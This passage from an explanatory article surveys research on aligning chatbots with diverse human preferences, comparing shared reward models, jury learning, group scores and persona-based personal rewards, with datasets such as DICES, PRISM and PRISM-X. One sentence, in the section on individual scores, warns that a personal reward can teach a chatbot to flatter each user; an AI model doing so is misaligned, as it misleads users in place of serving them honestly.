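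Ordinary RLHF can do much worse than this limit, especially when a KL constraint keeps the chatbot close to its original behaviour. Gölz and colleagues show that Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee. This method looks for a mixture of replies that no other allowed mixture beats in more than half of comparisons. In the hospital example, A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so the method would pick A whether or not C was available, though it would still send A to secular users.

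These theorems don't show how much value real chatbots lose, because they describe the worst possible population. They also take average value as the goal, which is an ethical choice that no theorem can settle. The distortion limit applies to comparisons, not directly to yes/no ratings. Gölz and colleagues mention a simpler voting model in which the chance that someone votes for an option equals its value to them, so counting votes reveals the best option. Yes/no ratings would work as well if the chance of a yes rose in a straight line with a reply's value. That seems unlikely, since a no can mean anything from mild dislike to deep hurt.

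### Evidence that groups differ

Most datasets have too few ratings of each message to show who disagrees with whom. To address this, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had 123 people in the United States judge the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. After removing 19 careless raters, they had 104 judgements of every conversation. A second set contains 990 conversations, each judged by 60 to 70 raters from the United States and India. *GRASP* (2023), a method for analysing disagreement between groups, uses the smaller set because every rater judged every conversation.

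A rater's judgement of a conversation counted as "unsafe" if they answered yes to any of 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems. About 60% of the judgements were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". The raters' majority verdict differed from a safety expert's in 34% of conversations. In nearly all of these, the expert thought the conversation was unsafe and the majority didn't.

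The evidence on demographic groups is less clear. By one measure, Latine raters agreed with one another significantly more than other racial and ethnic groups did, but by two others, White raters agreed most and multiracial raters least. Each racial or ethnic group had only 13 to 25 people, so DICES is better evidence that people disagree about safety than that any particular group has its own standard.

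PRISM, the dataset that Kirk and colleagues collected with sliders, covers a wider range of people and subjects. They had 1,500 people from 75 countries hold 8,011 conversations with 21 language models, often about values or controversial topics. Participants' favourite models depended on where they lived. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than it did overall, and one of the Mistral models ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Some of this may be chance, since the rankings also varied a lot between random samples of 100 people. People also disagreed about replies to nearly identical questions, so differences in what they asked can't be the whole explanation.

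No model suited everybody. When American participants saw the most popular model's reply alongside those of three random competitors, they chose it at most 45% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting different groups pick one model for everyone. A model picked by 100 white Americans seemed to do better on average across the American sample than one picked by 100 representative participants, but it left non-white participants worse off, which the average alone would not show.

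*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest survey, of 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant chose among four replies to each of 20 everyday requests. The researchers had selected most of the replies to express different values, which ranged from traditional and religious to secular on one dimension, and from physical and economic security to self-expression on another.

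People's preferences varied widely within each country, but 21 leading language models almost always gave secular, self-expressive answers in English. Only 41% of people had preferences within the range the models covered. The survey probably overstates disagreement about ordinary chatbot replies, because the researchers chose replies that would reveal disagreement. Most people preferred something near the middle, so the survey doesn't show populations split into two camps.

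Because the models' replies are similar, people who collect ratings of them can miss what some users would like. If the chatbot never writes reply A, users can't rate it, and the ratings won't show that religious users would like it. Zhang and colleagues found that when a model wrote four replies independently, the set included one with traditional values only 15% of the time. Asking a model for four replies that "represent diverse values" raised the figure to 60%.

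The Community Alignment dataset, built with this method, contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same replies, so researchers can study how they disagree.

### Real disagreement and careless rating

Some disagreement comes from carelessness. In *PRISM-X* (2026), Kirk, Leqi and colleagues brought back 530 of the PRISM participants and asked them to rate and rank the same four conversations. Participants' highest-rated conversation was also their top-ranked one only 68.8% of the time. If people contradict themselves this often within one session, two people can disagree without having different standards.

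If each person gives only one yes/no answer, we can't tell whether religious and secular users have different standards or every user has the same 62% chance of approving Reply A. Either could produce 62% approval, and in both cases two randomly chosen users would give the same answer 53% of the time.

Asking each person twice distinguishes these cases. If everyone has a 62% chance of saying yes, a person's two answers will match 53% of the time. With the two groups, a religious user's answers will match 82% of the time and a secular user's 68%, for an average of 76% across all users. A developer can therefore find out whether users really disagree by asking some of them about the same message again, after enough time for them to forget their first answer.

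A rater who always clicks yes is perfectly consistent, so consistency doesn't prove sincerity. Aroyo and colleagues removed raters who gave every conversation the same label or worked suspiciously fast. They acknowledge that these checks don't fully separate sincere beliefs from errors and the effects of badly designed questions.

Much of the disagreement seems to remain after such checks. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work on toxic comments in which, on average, more than a third of annotators disagreed with a "toxic" verdict even after a correction for noise. Taking dissenters' labels into account lowered a classifier's AUROC from 0.95 to 0.73. A classifier can therefore look nearly perfect at predicting the majority's view but predict individual people's views much less well.

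### Predicting the spread of ratings

One alternative to a single score is to predict how much people's opinions of a reply vary. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models that output a range of possible values for each reply, either as an average and a spread or as probabilities for several levels. They tested these models on a dataset in which raters chose the more helpful reply in half of the comparisons and the less harmful reply in the other half. The models weren't given the criterion used in each comparison, so it was hidden context.

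The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness showed up in the models' results. In the average-and-spread version, the text of the reply explained 89% of the variation in value when the training data covered only helpfulness, 77% when it covered only harmlessness, and 53% when it covered both.

The researchers then gave each reply a score near the bottom of its predicted range, so that a reply scored well only if it was acceptable in nearly every hidden context. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time. The better of the two cautious models did so 13.4% of the time, and its accuracy at judging helpfulness was only two percentage points lower than the ordinary model's.

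In the hospital example, a cautious rule would select B, which lowers average approval by two points but triples it among secular users. But caution can make a chatbot bland, because a minority that strongly dislikes a reply can block it even if most people love it. With one yes/no rating per person, a predicted approval of 0.62 already determines the spread of ratings, so a developer would need finer ratings, comparisons or repeated answers to learn more about it. Even then, the prediction doesn't show who disagrees or why, a limitation Gordon and colleagues point out for predicted distributions in general.

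### Choosing a jury

Gordon and colleagues' own method, jury learning, requires the developer to decide whose opinions count. It trains a model to predict how each individual annotator would label a new message. The developer specifies the makeup of a jury, for example six men and six women, with equal numbers from four ethnic groups. The system repeatedly draws annotators who fit that makeup from the dataset, predicts their votes and combines the votes into a verdict.

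Eighteen moderators of online communities designed juries for judging toxic comments. Compared with the dataset's own mix of annotators, these juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white people and 31.5 times the share of non-binary people. The change in membership reversed 14% of the verdicts. The model that predicted each juror's ratings was off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that gave everyone the same prediction.

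An advantage of this method is that it makes the choice of jury visible. An ordinary average also has a jury, made up of whoever happened to rate. The result can depend heavily on small changes in membership, so someone has to justify even a single seat. In the hospital example, a jury with seven religious members out of 12 would give A an average of 0.61 and choose it, while a jury with six would give A 0.55 and choose B.

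Jury learning also requires developers to collect personal details from raters and enough ratings from each person to predict their views. Most chatbot users rate too few messages for this, so paid annotators would be more practical. Since the jury reaches a single verdict, users who disagree with it still get a reply they dislike.

### Scores for groups

A chatbot that knows something about its users can send different replies to different groups, but the groups overlap. A user might be religious, young and Brazilian. Ten such yes/no categories produce 1,024 possible combinations, most of which have too few ratings to learn from.

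In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) address this with an algorithm that keeps a separate mixture of replies for each group and combines them when a user belongs to several groups. It needs only one comparison per user. They prove that, with enough data, every group gets the same worst-case guarantee that Nash learning gives the population as a whole. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite reply, and the KL constraint allows the chatbot to choose it, the group gets close to the best possible result.

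They tested the algorithm on comparisons simulated from people's ratings of four coffees. For the worst-served group, the best single choice would have been 1.28 times as good as what Nash learning provided, but only 1.08 times as good as what the new algorithm did. This is a clear improvement, though choosing among four coffees is much simpler than choosing a reply to someone in distress. Their other experiment used artificial ratings of six answers to one question.

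The main drawback is that the system must know which groups each user belongs to, both in training and in use. If the system in the hospital example guessed whether each user was religious and was right 80% of the time, average approval would be about 0.71, still well above 0.62. But users might reasonably object to a chatbot that guesses their religion from their messages. Scores are also less accurate for small groups. The error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of raters, so a group with a hundredth as many raters has about ten times the error.

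### Scores for individuals

Personal scores go further by predicting what each user would think. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a Meta project called Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction. A language model reads a user's past conversations and writes a short description of their preferences, called a persona. For each new request, the chatbot writes 64 candidate replies, and a reward model that takes the persona as input scores them. A version of DPO that also includes the persona then trains the chatbot to prefer the highest-scoring reply to the lowest-scoring one.

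The researchers compared this with training on the same requests using a reward model that wasn't given the persona. Another language model judged each chatbot's replies against the original ChatGPT replies in the WildChat collection. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each chatbot won.

| Training | Better fit to the user | Better at following the request | Better overall |
|---|---|---|---|
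| None (original Llama model) | 38.2 | 30.6 | 32.5 |
| Same reward for everyone | 52.7 | 43.3 | 47.9 |
| Reward based on the user's persona | 61.0 | 46.8 | 51.3 |

The persona improved the fit to the user by 8.3 points but the overall result by only 3.4. Most of the overall improvement over the original model came from training with the same reward for everyone. In a study with ten human judges, the personalised chatbot beat the original model 74% of the time, but the study didn't include the same-reward version, so it doesn't show how much the persona contributed.

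A second version of the method had the chatbot rewrite replies that users had complained about, and learn to prefer the rewrites. This improved the results on users' requests by 23.4 points when a reward model first removed the bad examples, but by only 2.5 points without that filtering. Training the personalised chatbot on conversations from 1,268 people also worked better than training it on the same amount of data from ten.

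A persona's accuracy depends on the user's history, and a new user has none. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that current reward models are poor at predicting individual preferences, and that making them larger doesn't reliably help. A personal score can also teach the chatbot to flatter each user in the way that works best on them.

### The case for a shared standard

The best evidence for a shared standard comes from PRISM-X. Kirk and colleagues fine-tuned two models on everyone's pooled PRISM ratings, and the second also learned a small set of numbers representing each person. Two years after giving those ratings, participants talked to both models without knowing which was which. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the shared model 4.33 points above the original model and the personalised one 5.78 points above it. Personalisation added only about 1.5 points, and people didn't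 rank the personalised model first significantly more often than the shared one. Giving a model a written description of the user made it less popular than the original, largely because its replies were shorter.

This suggests that most of what people want from a chatbot is the same for everyone, but the experiment may underestimate the value of personal scores. According to Zhang and colleagues, the median PRISM participant had made only 19 comparisons, which is very little data for learning one person's tastes. They also showed that standard training methods couldn't learn a preference for religious or secular replies from PRISM, because its replies were too similar. Both fine-tuned models wrote longer replies, which participants tended to prefer. After correcting for length, the personalised model kept more of its advantage than the shared one did.

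People also agree more about some qualities of a response than others. When Jin and colleagues had a language model infer the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users, 84.5% seemed to prefer a serious, formal tone and only 4.9% a casual one. They seemed more divided on length, with 49.9% preferring long answers and 36.0% short ones. A single standard would suit most people on tone, at least for that kind of use, but would disappoint many on length.

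Keeping a shared standard also has advantages where people disagree. A chatbot's reply can affect people other than the user. If it drafts a message to a user's wife, for example, her view of what is appropriate should count even though she never rates the replies. Outsiders can also inspect and criticise one public standard much more easily than millions of private ones.

These arguments are much weaker for choices that mainly affect the user, such as the length of an answer or whether condolences mention God, because the developer can ask users what they prefer. In PRISM-X, participants gave an average acceptability rating of 74 out of 100 to personalisation based on preferences they had deliberately expressed, compared with 52 for methods that inferred preferences from things like demographics or past chats. The chatbot can give reply A to users who have said they welcome religious comfort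 and reply B to those who have said they don't, without guessing anyone's religion.
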